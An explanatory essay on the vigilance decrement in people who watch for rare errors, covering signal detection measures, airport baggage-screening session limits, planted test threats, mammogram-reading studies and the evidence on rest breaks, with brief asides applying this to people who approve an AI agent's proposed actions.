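# Rest breaks, task rotation and shift limits for people who watch for rare errors

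## What declines during a long watch

The vigilance decrement is the drop in detection, or the slowing of responses, that occurs as a person keeps watching for infrequent signals. It affects people who spend most of their working day finding nothing wrong, such as radar operators, factory inspectors, guards watching screens and, more recently, people who approve or reject an AI agent's proposed actions one by one. Their schedulers can change the length of a session (one unbroken stretch of watching), the rest between sessions, the mix of duties and the hours worked in a day. Which of these is worth changing depends on what gets worse with time on task, which is measured in minutes elapsed or items judged since the person started or last stopped. Psychologists have argued about this since the early 1960s, and the balance of evidence has shifted more than once.

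### Mackworth's clock

Research on this decline began during the Second World War, when British aircrew searched the Bay of Biscay by radar for German U-boats. The National Research Council's chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the observers missed more and more of the blips as a flight went on, even though they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why. He built a laboratory task that reproduced the tedium of watching a radar screen but little else about the job.

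In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a test in which a six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one equal step each second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and the participant had to report it. Shalev gives 12 skips in 20 minutes, while other accounts give 12 in 30 minutes. The prevalence, which is the share of items that are real targets, was therefore between one movement in 100 and one in 150.

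Over a two-hour watch, detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then drifted down more slowly, on the figures in *Vigilance and Target Detection*. People also took longer to report the skips they did catch, as Noyes notes in a short history of the field. Mackworth then varied the conditions. When participants worked two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them, they recovered completely. In another condition they waited for a telephone message while they watched. The waiting made them worse overall, but when the call came, an hour in, and urged them to try harder, detection rose sharply. A second display, which supposedly showed an aircraft entering a danger zone where signals would be more frequent, made no difference. (Mackworth also found that amphetamines helped for a while.)

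Later studies with many other tasks found the decline at roughly the same point. A 1974 review, cited in the National Research Council chapter, found that the loss was complete within 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it occurred in the first 15. These figures are averages, which limits their use as a rule. Hemmerich and colleagues point out that the smooth curve, steep at first and then flat, fits groups well but individuals badly.

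### The same loss from different causes

Mackworth's curve shows only the hit rate, the share of real targets that the person reports. It leaves out the false alarm rate, the share of harmless items that the person wrongly reports. At a symposium in 1961, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent argued that nobody could interpret the hit rate without the false alarm rate. He used signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists had developed in the 1950s.

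Under that theory every item leaves the watcher with some amount of evidence that it is a target. Targets leave more on average, but both kinds of item vary, so their two bell curves overlap. The watcher reports a target whenever the evidence passes a cutoff. Sensitivity is how well the person tells targets from harmless items, whatever their readiness to say yes. Its usual measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations:

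d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. The criterion is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. One simple measure of it is −z(false alarm rate), which is how far the cutoff is above the average harmless item.

Suppose an inspector judges 1,000 glass vials, of which 20 are cracked, a prevalence of 2%. At the start of the watch, the inspector finds 16 of the cracked vials and wrongly rejects 49 sound ones. An hour later, the inspector finds only 13 cracked vials in the next 1,000. There are three possible explanations for this drop.

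| State of the inspector | Cracked vials found, of 20 | Sound vials rejected, of 980 | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 16 | 49 | 80% | 5.0% | 2.49 | 1.64 |
| Sensitivity fell | 13 | 49 | 65% | 5.0% | 2.03 | 1.64 |
| Criterion rose | 13 | 17 | 65% | 1.7% | 2.50 | 2.11 |
| Attention lapsed on 19% of vials | 13 | 40 | 65% | 4.1% | 2.13 | 1.74 |

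In the second row, cracks stand out less to the inspector, who needs as much evidence as before to call one. In the third, the inspector sees cracks as well as ever (the extra 0.01 in d′ comes from rounding to whole vials) but has become more reluctant to call them. In the last, the inspector judges four vials in five exactly as a fresh inspector would and passes the rest without looking. A supervisor who counts only the cracked vials found would see the same loss in all three rows.

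A rest break is an obvious remedy for the decline in the second row, if the inspector's ability to tell cracked vials from sound ones has worn down through use. It may do nothing for the stricter criterion in the third row. When sound vials outnumber cracked ones by 49 to 1, a stricter criterion is sensible in one respect, because the inspector makes 24 errors in all, compared with 53 when fresh. People seem to become stricter as they learn how rare targets are. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field's first 75 years, describes the psychologist Angus Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies. Watchers at first overestimated how common targets were and reported too many, then cut back until the number of reports roughly matched the number of real targets.

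On Craig's account, a rest break gives the inspector no reason to return with a looser criterion, because cracked vials are no more common after the break than before it. Changing what the inspector expects should help, for instance through planted test items (harmless imitations of targets, inserted into real work) or prompt feedback on misses. Studies in *Vigilance and Target Detection* are consistent with this, since people trained with frequent signals later detected more than people trained with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in the test. However, Broadbent suspected that recovery after a rest was also a change of criterion. A break might disturb the inspector's expectations as well as relieve tiredness, and only the false alarm rate can show which has happened.

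### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses

In 1963, researchers reported conflicting findings about what changes during a watch. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that time on task raised the criterion but left sensitivity (d′) unchanged. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, who asked people to spot brief pauses in a moving clock hand, found that d′ fell. Klein and Feltmate trace the later debate. By 1977 John Swets, one of the founders of signal detection theory, had surveyed dozens of experiments and found that a stricter criterion often explained the whole decrement and nearly always explained part of it. Where d′ fell reliably, it fell by about 20%.

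To reconcile the findings, Raja Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity (d′) declines only when items come fast and the watcher must compare each one with a standard held in memory. In his 1979 experiment, people listened for either a slightly louder tone among identical tones or a tone buried in a burst of noise, at 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Hits and false alarms declined in all four conditions, but d′ declined only when people listened for the louder tone at the fast rate.

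In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity declined in the great majority of them, with a mean effect size of 0.73. For two decades afterwards, it was reasonable to believe that tired watchers become less able to tell errors from normal events.

Measured sensitivity (d′) can fall during a watch even when the person discriminates as well as before, because many vigilance tasks are so easy that people hardly ever report a harmless item. If an inspector wrongly rejects no sound vials to begin with, a stricter criterion cannot lower that number. It lowers only the hit rate, and the calculated d′ falls as a result. Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this argument in 2016 with an experiment in which people watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged creatures. One group also saw lures, the names of creatures without four legs,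 exactly as often as targets. Sensitivity appeared to decline when calculated over all the words, but only the criterion changed when the analysis was limited to targets and lures, where people made enough false alarms to measure.

Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of the research and theoretical underpinnings*, objected to the theory, methods and analysis of Thomson and colleagues. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019), an attempt at replication, reproduced the 2016 result with corrected detection measures but not with the traditional ones. Because the result depends so heavily on the choice of measure, it is a poor basis for setting working hours.

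A better method is to vary the strength of the targets. Plotting the share of "yes" answers against target strength gives an S-shaped curve, and each possible cause of the decline changes the curve differently. A change of criterion shifts it sideways, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses, when a person stops attending to the task altogether, lower its upper end because the person misses even obvious targets. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults and found evidence for all three changes.

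Since then the case for lost sensitivity has weakened. Klein and Feltmate report that when another group applied the same method to a large existing dataset, lapses accounted for the apparent decline in sensitivity. The preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* describes a harder test, with conditions chosen to provoke a loss of sensitivity. Its 356 participants judged whether two small marks were unusually far apart, 40 times a minute and through moving visual noise. The criterion rose and lapses became more frequent, but the statistical comparison decisively favored no loss of sensitivity. A reanalysis in the preprint also traces an earlier report of such a loss to a badly specified model.

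These tasks all depend on sight or hearing. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley tested one that depends on judgment. Each trial showed a column of four three-digit readings for a second and a half, and participants had to decide whether the numbers came from the higher of two overlapping ranges. They did on one trial in five. Between the first four minutes and the last, participants lapsed more often and, when they lapsed, guessed "yes" less often. They also became slightly more precise in estimating the average. These changes partly cancelled out, so the net effect on detection was modest. This was one short task with fairly common targets, but it gives some reason to doubt that performance declines in work with symbols the way it does in watching a radar screen.

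Klein and Feltmate think it is unjustified to dismiss all sensitivity losses, and they want the older comparison of task types repeated with methods that avoid the artefact. That seems right, but people who plan shifts can no longer assume without evidence that a fall in hits reflects lost sensitivity. It is more likely to come from reluctance to report errors and from inattention, unless the items arrive quickly and the watcher must hold the standard of comparison in memory.

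### Why it happens, and what each explanation recommends

The oldest explanation still in wide use is resource depletion, the idea that constant discrimination uses up a limited supply of mental capacity faster than the person can replenish it. In its favor, Hemmerich and colleagues cite findings that the decrement grows when the task gets harder and when the person has lost sleep. Helton and Russell (2015) argue that the depleted resources are the specific executive resources the task uses, not general willpower. If they are right, rest should work best, and another duty should help only to the extent that it spares those resources, so moving an inspector from vials to ampoules would achieve almost nothing.

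Mackworth's participants had been watching for an hour without a break when a single telephone message immediately improved their detection. This is hard to explain if detection declines because a limited supply of mental resources runs out. Perhaps the participants had reserves they weren't using, but in that case the supply had not run out, and something else must explain why they held back.

Others blame monotony. A dull task bores people, their minds wander, and they miss targets. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, gave 310 students a ten-minute task in which they pressed a key for every digit except 3, and interrupted them 15 times to ask where their attention had been. From the first third of the task to the last, an index of accuracy fell by about 7% while reported mind wandering rose by 26%. Students whose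 mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy (the two trends correlated at −0.48). The correlation can't show which came first, since people who notice themselves failing may give up and let their minds wander. If monotony is the cause, however, switching to any other task, such as filing, should restore detection as well as a rest of the same length.

Thomson and colleagues proposed an explanation that falls between these two views. In their account, mental capacity stays constant, but the control that keeps it on the task weakens, and attention returns to mind-wandering, which they regard as the mind's default.

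Rubinstein's dynamic-allocation theory starts from a difference in response times. In Mackworth's test, people slowed down as their performance declined, but in search work such as industrial inspection or screening X-ray images, they speed up. The difference appears to depend on how people have to answer. Where every item needs a response, a quick "clear" disposes of it and saves the effort of a full search. According to the theory, watchers tactically withdraw attention from work that offers too little reward. Hits, false alarms and response times should then all fall together, and a supervisor can look for this pattern in ordinary logs.

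Scheduling more rest would not remove the motive to hurry, because a rested inspector who gains nothing from a careful search has the same motive as a tired one. Feedback, planted test items or a minimum viewing time would act on that motive directly. Rewards alone may not be enough, since Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards improved performance only briefly.

These accounts can all be true of the same person in one afternoon. The recent evidence of lapses and shifting criteria fits monotony and economizing better than depletion, and the preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* interprets it that way. Dropping rest on that basis would be rash. Mackworth's half-hour break fully restored performance, but a break is a change of task as well as a rest, so the result shows only that stopping helps.

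### Measuring what a remedy brings back

To compare a rest break with a change of duty or a cup of coffee, one needs a common scale. The restored share is the part of the lost detection that a measure brings back:

restored share = (detection after the measure − detection just before it) ÷ (detection when fresh − detection just before it)

The share of lost detection that a measure restores ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If an inspector finds 80% of cracked vials when fresh, 65% just before a break and 74% just after it, the break has restored 9 of the 15 percentage points lost, a share of 0.6. Mackworth's half-hour break restored detection fully, so its share is 1.

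The restored share is unreliable when the loss is small or targets are few. With 20 cracked vials in a batch, a single vial changes the hit rate by five points, a third of the whole loss in this example. The restored share also depends on how strict the inspector is, because the hit rate does. The inspector in the third row of the table, whose criterion had risen, could get from 65% back to 74% just by becoming less strict, but would reject about 32 sound vials per thousand instead of 17. The restored share would again be 0.6, although d′ had never fallen and the break had not improved the inspector's ability to tell cracked vials from sound ones. Any report of a restored share for hits should therefore include the false alarm rate before and after the break.

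## How long one session should last

The best-known limit on session length is in Regulation 2015/1998, which sets detailed security rules for airports in the European Union. Under the consolidated text from the European Commission (2023), people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must then stop reviewing images for at least ten minutes, though they may do other work, such as searching bags by hand.

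The word "normally" in this limit allows exceptions, and the limit applies only while images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. The published text doesn't define an interruption, so a screener on a quiet morning could probably stay at the screen for an hour without breaking the rule.

The present wording dates from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1116/2013* (2013), which also extended the limit to hold baggage and cargo. Its preamble gives clarity, harmonisation and simplification as the reasons for the changes and mentions no research on attention. Later amendments have not changed the 20-minute limit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) allows detection software to analyse images from explosive-detection scanners in place of a screener, but the limit still applies to screeners who review images. The European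 Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) deals mainly with access, cargo and supplies.

In the United States, screeners have worked turns of about 30 minutes at the X-ray screen. The Transportation Security Administration, the federal agency in charge of them, treats its operating procedures as security-sensitive, so it is hard to confirm whether they still do.

Neither figure seems to come from a study of baggage screening. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, found no source for the European limit except an airport security expert, who told them in 2019 that it was believed to be based on vigilance research. That is plausible, since at least half of the eventual decline in laboratory volunteers' performance occurs within 15 minutes. But the same research has led to other limits. Mackworth recommended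 30 minutes, according to Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, and British guidance for laboratories that screen cervical samples calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes.

Shorter sessions require more staff. A screener who alternates 20 minutes of images with 10 minutes away from them spends two thirds of the time at the screen, so eight screens need 12 people. With 40-minute sessions and the same 10 minutes away, eight screens need 10. Screeners can use the time away for other work if the checkpoint has any. However, airports increasingly move image review to quiet rooms elsewhere in the building, and Buser (2023) points out in the doctoral thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that screeners then lose time going back and forth.

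### Planting threats in real baggage

To find out whether screeners get worse after 20 minutes, an airport has to know which threats they missed. Real bombs and guns are too rare to measure this, so many airports use threat image projection, a system that adds a prerecorded picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a randomly chosen passenger's bag. The screener marks the object or lets the bag through. The system then reveals the planted threat and records whether the screener caught it.

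These planted test items appear on about 1–4% of bags, according to Buser. They raise the prevalence of targets, which makes screeners more likely to report them, and they give the airport a hit rate for each screener. (An employer could plant dangerous commands among an AI agent's proposed actions in the same way.)

The hit rate on planted images is an imperfect measure of how well screeners detect real threats. In one analysis that Buser cites, a third of the images looked unrealistic, so a screener might learn to recognize fake images rather than weapons. Buser compared hit rates at a large European airport with the results of covert tests, in which people try to carry real threat items past the checkpoint. She concluded that planted images can be a valid measure of real detection if there are about 100 per screener.

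In the field study by Buser and colleagues, screeners on the ordinary 20-minute schedule each saw an average of 175 planted threats in 63.5 sessions, or fewer than three per session. At that rate, it takes about 36 sessions to present the hundred planted threats a supervisor needs to judge one screener, so one bad afternoon shows very little about a screener's ability.

Another weakness of planted threats is that they don't provide a false alarm rate. The airport knows how many bags each screener sent for a hand search, but usually has no record of which ones held a forbidden item. The share of bags sent for a search is only a rough substitute for the false alarm rate, because many passengers do carry forbidden items such as water bottles and penknives.

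### Baggage screeners after 20 minutes

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) measured how well screeners at one airport detected planted threats during sessions of up to 30 minutes. According to Buser and colleagues' summary, time on task affected detection only in combination with task load, the number of images judged per minute. The hit rate held steady when screeners judged few images a minute, but above 5.4 images a minute it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

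The share of threats missed rose from 6% to 13% by minute 30, and most of that increase came in the last ten minutes. This looks like a good argument for the European limit, at least at busy times. The effect is smaller when averaged over a whole session. If the hit rate fell in a straight line between the reported points, a 20-minute session would catch about 93% of threats and a 30-minute session just under 92%.

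Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested the 20-minute limit with professional screeners, who judged simulated cabin bags for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other took no breaks. Detection did not fall in either group. The breaks did reduce distress, which is a reason to keep them even if they don't improve detection.

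When one bag in eight held a target, the screeners raised fewer false alarms in the second 20 minutes than in the first, and they became steadily faster throughout the hour. They seem to have adopted a stricter criterion of the kind Craig described, with no loss of sensitivity.

That conclusion depends on how one measures sensitivity. The usual measure, d′, assumes that the evidence from targets varies as much as the evidence from harmless items. In X-ray images it varies more, presumably because a threat can be anything from an obvious pistol to a few wires behind a laptop. Buser and colleagues found that another measure, dₐ, worked better:

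dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Here, s is the spread of the evidence from harmless bags divided by the spread from bags with threats, about 0.6 in this work. Suppose a screener starts with 80% hits and 5% false alarms, then becomes stricter and cuts false alarms to 2%. If dₐ stays at 2.22, hits drop to about 72%. But d′ rises from 2.49 to 2.65, so a supervisor who relied on d′ would conclude that the screener had improved.

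### Four months at an airport

Buser and colleagues ran an 18-week field study at an international airport to test longer sessions with real bags and waiting passengers, which a simulation can't do. They randomly assigned screeners to sessions of up to 60 minutes or the usual 20 minutes. They analysed the last 16 weeks and included only screeners who completed at least eight sessions, 22 in the long-session group and 19 controls. All of them worked in a remote room near the checkpoint and had at most 20 seconds to decide on each bag. The national aviation authorities had agreed to the trial on condition that it would stop immediately if security suffered.

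The screeners judged 436,512 images in 2,376 sessions. On average, the two groups performed almost identically.

| Measure | Up to 60 minutes | Usual 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Planted threats found | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for hand search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

As the first row shows, the study in effect compared 35 minutes with 21, because few sessions ran anywhere near the full hour. The groups were also small, and their members varied widely. Given the reported spread, the difference in hit rates has a margin of error of more than four percentage points either way. The result rules out a collapse in detection after 20 minutes, but the study could have missed a loss of three or four points.

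The more sensitive analysis looks within the long sessions, at how hits changed as time passed and task load varied. The published odds ratios give this formula for the odds of finding a planted threat:

odds = 6.173 × 0.934ᵗ × 0.872ʷ × 0.869ᵗʷ

In this formula, t is time on task and w is task load, each in standard deviations above or below its average. The formula as written applies to early afternoon, the study's reference period. For a screener late in a session (t = 1) under a high load (w = 1), the odds of a hit are 6.173 × 0.934 × 0.872 × 0.869 = 4.37, so the hit rate is 4.37 ÷ 5.37, or 81%. The hit rates for the other combinations are calculated the same way.

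| Task load | Hit rate early in the session (t = −1) | Hit rate late in the session (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Low (w = −1) | 87% | 88% |
| Average (w = 0) | 87% | 85% |
| High (w = 1) | 87% | 81% |

All three rows start with screeners detecting 87% of planted threats, and only the bottom row shows a large drop, to 81% late in the session under a high load. The change at an average load was too small to distinguish from chance.

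The article's text evidently omits a minus sign where it gives the combined effect of time and load as +0.140, which would mean that hits rise from 83% to 85% during a busy session. The table's odds ratio of 0.869 corresponds to −0.140, which agrees with the fall that the researchers describe.

As time passed, screeners also worked faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search. Rubinstein's dynamic-allocation theory, in which watchers conserve effort, predicts this pattern. Boredom is a poor explanation because it should do the most harm when there is little to look at, yet these screeners' performance declined least when the load was low. But without a proper false alarm rate, the study can't show whether screeners applied a stricter criterion for flagging bags or became less able to detect threats.

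### When screeners choose when to stop

Screeners in the long-session group could stop whenever they felt tired or unable to concentrate, which makes the results harder to apply to an airport that fixes its sessions at 40 or 60 minutes. If half the screeners tired at 30 minutes and left, the hit rate for minute 50 would come only from screeners who had not tired, and it would be higher than if everyone had stayed. The statistical model allows for some screeners and some sessions being better than others throughout, but it can't account for the threats that tired screeners would have missed if they had stayed.

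How often this happened is uncertain. Screeners noted a reason for ending early in 436 of the long group's 1,170 sessions, and they had chosen to stop in only 129 of those. Fifteen people accounted for all 129. Buser and colleagues later asked 15 members of the group about session length. On average, they said that screening became difficult after 39 minutes and that about 32 minutes was ideal.

The study gives little support for abolishing the limit and trusting screeners to notice when they are slipping and stop. Their detection clearly fell only when the load was high, yet the sessions they ended themselves were no shorter under high load and, if anything, ran slightly longer (p = 0.059).

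Choice may still be worth offering for other reasons. The long-session group reported no more distress or worry than the controls and felt more engaged in the work. The researchers suggest that having control over when to stop contributed to this, but the quiet room and the novelty of the trial may have too.

### Two hundred mammograms

The largest study of time on task in real work comes from breast cancer screening in England. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the decisions of 360 qualified readers on the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. About 1% of the women had a cancer that was found by screening or revealed by symptoms within three years, so targets were about as rare as the skips of Mackworth's clock. Readers worked at their own speed and chose their own breaks. The researchers treated any gap of 20 minutes without a decision as a break, and counted how many women's mammograms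 each reader had examined since their last break.

Cancer detection did not fall significantly over 200 cases, which take two hours to read at the median of 36 seconds per case. The share of women the readers recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.69% by the hundredth case and 3.24% by the two-hundredth. The average time per case dropped from 74 seconds to 55.

The order of the women can't explain this pattern. The data came from a trial in which, for half the women, two readers went through the same batch in opposite orders, and recalls and reading times fell for both readers. This makes it unlikely that the pattern arose because clinics listed women at higher risk first or readers saved awkward cases for later. The pattern also persisted when the researchers compared only sessions of a given minimum length, and when they checked the cases that readers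 had moved.

Detection may still have fallen, even though the fall was not statistically significant. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, or 40 such steps, this compounds to a best estimate of about an 8% drop in the odds, with an interval from a drop of about a fifth to a rise of 3%.

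An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women found that detection fell by 5% over the first 100 cases. The English estimate for 100 cases works out to a fall of about 4%. These results look much closer than the studies' headline findings, although Taylor-Phillips and colleagues present the two studies as partly in conflict. It seems quite possible that readers detect slightly fewer cancers over a long session, while false alarms fall by much more.

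Both results fit a criterion that becomes stricter with time. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no matching change in d′. They suggest that English readers recall so many women with only faint signs of cancer that they can stop recalling those with the faintest signs and miss very few cancers. Breaks partly reversed the shift. The recall rate was about 5% at the start of the working day and 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more. The recalls that returned after a break were therefore mostly false alarms. Whether that is a benefit depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against several women recalled unnecessarily.

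### Why people at work hold up better

In laboratory tests, detection falls within half an hour, but it falls little or not at all among mammogram readers and screeners working at an ordinary pace. Several differences between the laboratory and the workplace could explain this, and the studies above help to rank them.

The most convincing explanation is that the item stays in view until the person has finished inspecting it. When Mackworth's pointer skipped a step, the evidence was gone a second later, so a participant who daydreamed for three seconds missed it. A radiologist can make up for the same lapse by spending three more seconds on the mammogram. Baggage screeners have a time limit, but they took under four seconds on average out of the 20 allowed, which leaves plenty of time for a short lapse. This also explains why a high load should be the exception, since a long queue makes it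 harder to make up for a pause.

Motivation is a less satisfactory explanation. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue that volunteers in an experiment know that no one will die if they miss a target, but high stakes seem neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent a decline. Wartime radar operators had lives at stake, yet according to a 1944 report their performance dropped after 30 minutes when they searched for submarines and after 45 when they searched for aircraft. The screeners in the 60-minute simulation faced no real bombs, and their performance did not decline.

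Expertise probably helps. English readers must examine the mammograms of at least 5,000 women a year, and experts can sense that something is wrong with an image within a quarter of a second. If readers get much of the information they need from the first glance, they can shorten the search that follows without losing much accuracy. Experience would also explain why professional screeners coped with an hour of simulated bags, but it can't be the full explanation, because the radar operators were trained too.

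Freedom to take breaks also differs, but none of these studies varied it on its own. Planted targets are useful at airports, but they can't be essential, since the mammogram readers had none.

The evidence from real work is thin. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database and only four, before their own, from real working conditions. (Their count leaves out Meuter and Lacherez.) One of the four followed 16 radar operators and found no decline, in contrast to the wartime report. With so little evidence, it would be rash to assume that skilled workers are immune. It makes more sense to ask whether a particular job keeps the item in view until the person has decided, and who sets the pace. Someone who can leave an AI agent's proposed command on the screen until they decide is in a similar position to the radiologist. If the command expires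 after ten seconds, or forty more are waiting behind it, the job is closer to screening at a busy checkpoint.

### Whether to cap minutes, items or pace

A limit in minutes is easy to write and enforce, which may be why regulators like it. But it doesn't control workload, since a screener might check 60 bags in 20 minutes on a quiet morning and 160 in the holiday rush. The evidence that the limit helps detection is good only for the busier session.

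A limit on the number of images shortens the session as the pace rises. With a cap of 150 images, a screener would work for 50 minutes at three images a minute, 28 minutes at 5.4 and 19 minutes at eight. But a cap also rewards rushing, because screeners can reach a break sooner by clearing bags without looking at them properly. The field study is another reason to doubt this kind of limit, because at a low load hits held steady however many images had accumulated. The number of images alone does not seem to make screeners miss more.

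The evidence is strongest for pace, since both airport studies found that performance fell only when the load was high. A supervisor can limit the load by opening another lane, slowing the belt or sending some images to a colleague. This would not have helped much overall at the airport in the field study, because only 15% of images came at a high load. It would help more at an airport that is always busy.

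No single cap would suit every airport. The 5.4 images a minute in Meuter and Lacherez's study was the median at their airport. In the field study, the long-session group averaged roughly seven a minute, going by the published totals, and showed no clear fall. Bags, scanners and staff differ between airports, so each would have to use its planted threats to find its own threshold.

It is also uncertain whether a high task load causes screeners to miss more. Buser and colleagues calculated load from the number of images a screener had judged per minute since the session began, so a screener who starts to skimp gets through more images and appears to be under a higher load. If skimping caused the misses, a slower belt would help less than the figures suggest, and a minimum viewing time or quick feedback might help more. An experiment that set the belt speed at random would show whether load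 causes misses.

Until then, the two kinds of limit are best used together. Where a queue sets a fast pace, 20 minutes is a sensible maximum, as Meuter and Lacherez's figures suggest that people miss more in the next ten. Where people control their own pace and each item stays until they have dealt with it, 30 to 40 minutes looks safe. Buser and colleagues recommend the same range for baggage screening, provided that other airports first repeat the result in remote rooms and then at noisy checkpoints. The evidence for sessions longer than 40 minutes comes mostly from mammogram readers, who are highly selected and trained. People should always be free to stop sooner, but a cap on pace is still needed.

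A single limit will still suit some people better than others. In the field study, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hits as time on task, task load, date and hour of day combined. Personal limits would be hard to set, though, because each one would require so many planted threats. An airport would need about 580 early in a screener's sessions and 580 late to have an 80% chance of confirming that the screener's hit rate falls from 87% to 81%. The long-session screeners saw an average of 287 each in 16 weeks, so collecting enough would take well over a year. A supervisor can find out much sooner who detects poorly in general, and can set the session length from the whole team's pooled results.

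## When to rest, for how long, and what rest restores

A limit on session length helps detection only if people come back from the break better at the task than when they stopped. Mackworth's participants did, but their break was as long as the half-hour sessions on either side of it. An employer who copied that pattern all day would need two people for every screen. Colquhoun reported in 1959 that a short rest helped people with a task resembling industrial inspection. A US Army research programme then tested rest more thoroughly.

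### Ten minutes outside the booth

*Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) describes 14 experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees at Fort Bliss, Texas. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth facing a ring of 20 small red lamps. The lamps lit in turn, four a second, so that a point of light seemed to travel round the ring. Occasionally a lamp failed to light, and the trainee had to press a button.

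Two of the experiments, with 40 trainees each, tested rest. In each, half the trainees watched for 90 minutes without stopping, and the other half left the booth for ten minutes after the first half-hour and again after the second. Lamps failed 24 times an hour in one experiment (a prevalence of one in 600) and six times an hour in the other (one in 2,400). In both experiments, detection dropped markedly among trainees who had no breaks but stayed high and almost constant for the whole watch among those who rested.

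Because these breaks came at fixed points and the researchers averaged hits over each half-hour, the restored share needs a slightly different form here. It compares people who rested with people who did not, at the same point in the watch:

restored share = (detection with breaks − detection without) ÷ (detection when fresh − detection without)

Bergum and Lehr give the hit rates only as graphs, but a group whose hit rate hardly declines has a share close to 1. The breaks took up 20 of the 110 minutes, or 18% of the time. The researchers thought even shorter breaks might have worked as well.

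They did not report false alarms for these two experiments, so the trainees who rested may simply have stayed more willing to press the button. At the lower signal rate, each trainee had only three chances per half-hour to detect a failure. Even so, the difference between the groups was too large to put down to chance in either experiment, which is impressive with only 20 people in each group.

Supervision also helped. In another experiment, a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant visited trainees about four times during a 135-minute watch and pointed out any failures they had missed. By the final period the supervised trainees were 46% ahead of the unsupervised ones, a wider gap than rest had produced. This result counts against resource depletion, as does the effect of the telephone message in Mackworth's test. Bergum and Lehr concluded that the decline was mainly a matter of motivation.

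Their last experiment combined the most effective measures over 150 minutes. Supervised pairs who took no breaks did slightly better than every combination that included four ten-minute breaks, though the differences could have been due to chance. This is weaker evidence against rest than it looks, because the researchers counted a signal as detected if either member of a pair reported it. Two people who each independently miss 20% of signals will together miss only 4%, and a pair lost that advantage when one member was resting.

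### How quickly the gain fades

People perform best in the first minutes after a break, so measuring performance then can make the break look more useful than it is. Julian Lim and Kenneth Kwok studied this in 2016 with 71 participants, who worked for three 15-minute blocks with breaks of one, five or ten minutes in between. The participants listened to 20 tones a minute and clicked when a tone became quieter at the very end, which happened with one tone in four. During breaks, they sat looking at a cross on the screen.

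The breaks made people faster. After the first one, the average response time fell from 501 to 448 milliseconds. Ten-minute breaks improved speed by about nine percentage points more than one-minute or five-minute breaks did. But people also slowed down again more quickly after a long break, and on average they were back to their old speed within five to seven minutes, however long the break was. Individuals varied greatly around these averages. The hit rate fell by about seven points between the first and third blocks, and longer breaks did not slow that fall. Since everyone had breaks, the experiment can't show how far the hit rate would have fallen without them.

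Lim and Kwok suspected that people who had rested for ten minutes overestimated how much they had recovered and started at a pace they could not keep up. Part of this pattern of a fast start and a steep slowdown may be statistical, because a straight line fitted to noisy response times tends to climb too steeply if it starts too low. The pattern weakened but did not disappear when Lim and Kwok allowed for this.

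A longer break did not make the gain last much longer in *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022). Nineteen young adults took a 30-minute test three times, pressing a key whenever a red dot appeared. In one session they worked straight through. In the other two they stopped halfway for 15 minutes, once to sit still and once to ride an exercise bicycle. Both breaks made responses faster straight afterwards. But by the last three minutes, responses were slower than at the start by 8.3% with rest, 7.0% with cycling and 11.8% with no break. The restored share at that point was (11.8 − 8.3) ÷ 11.8, or 0.30, for rest and 0.41 for cycling. With so few participants, the amount of slowing over the whole session did not differ reliably between conditions.

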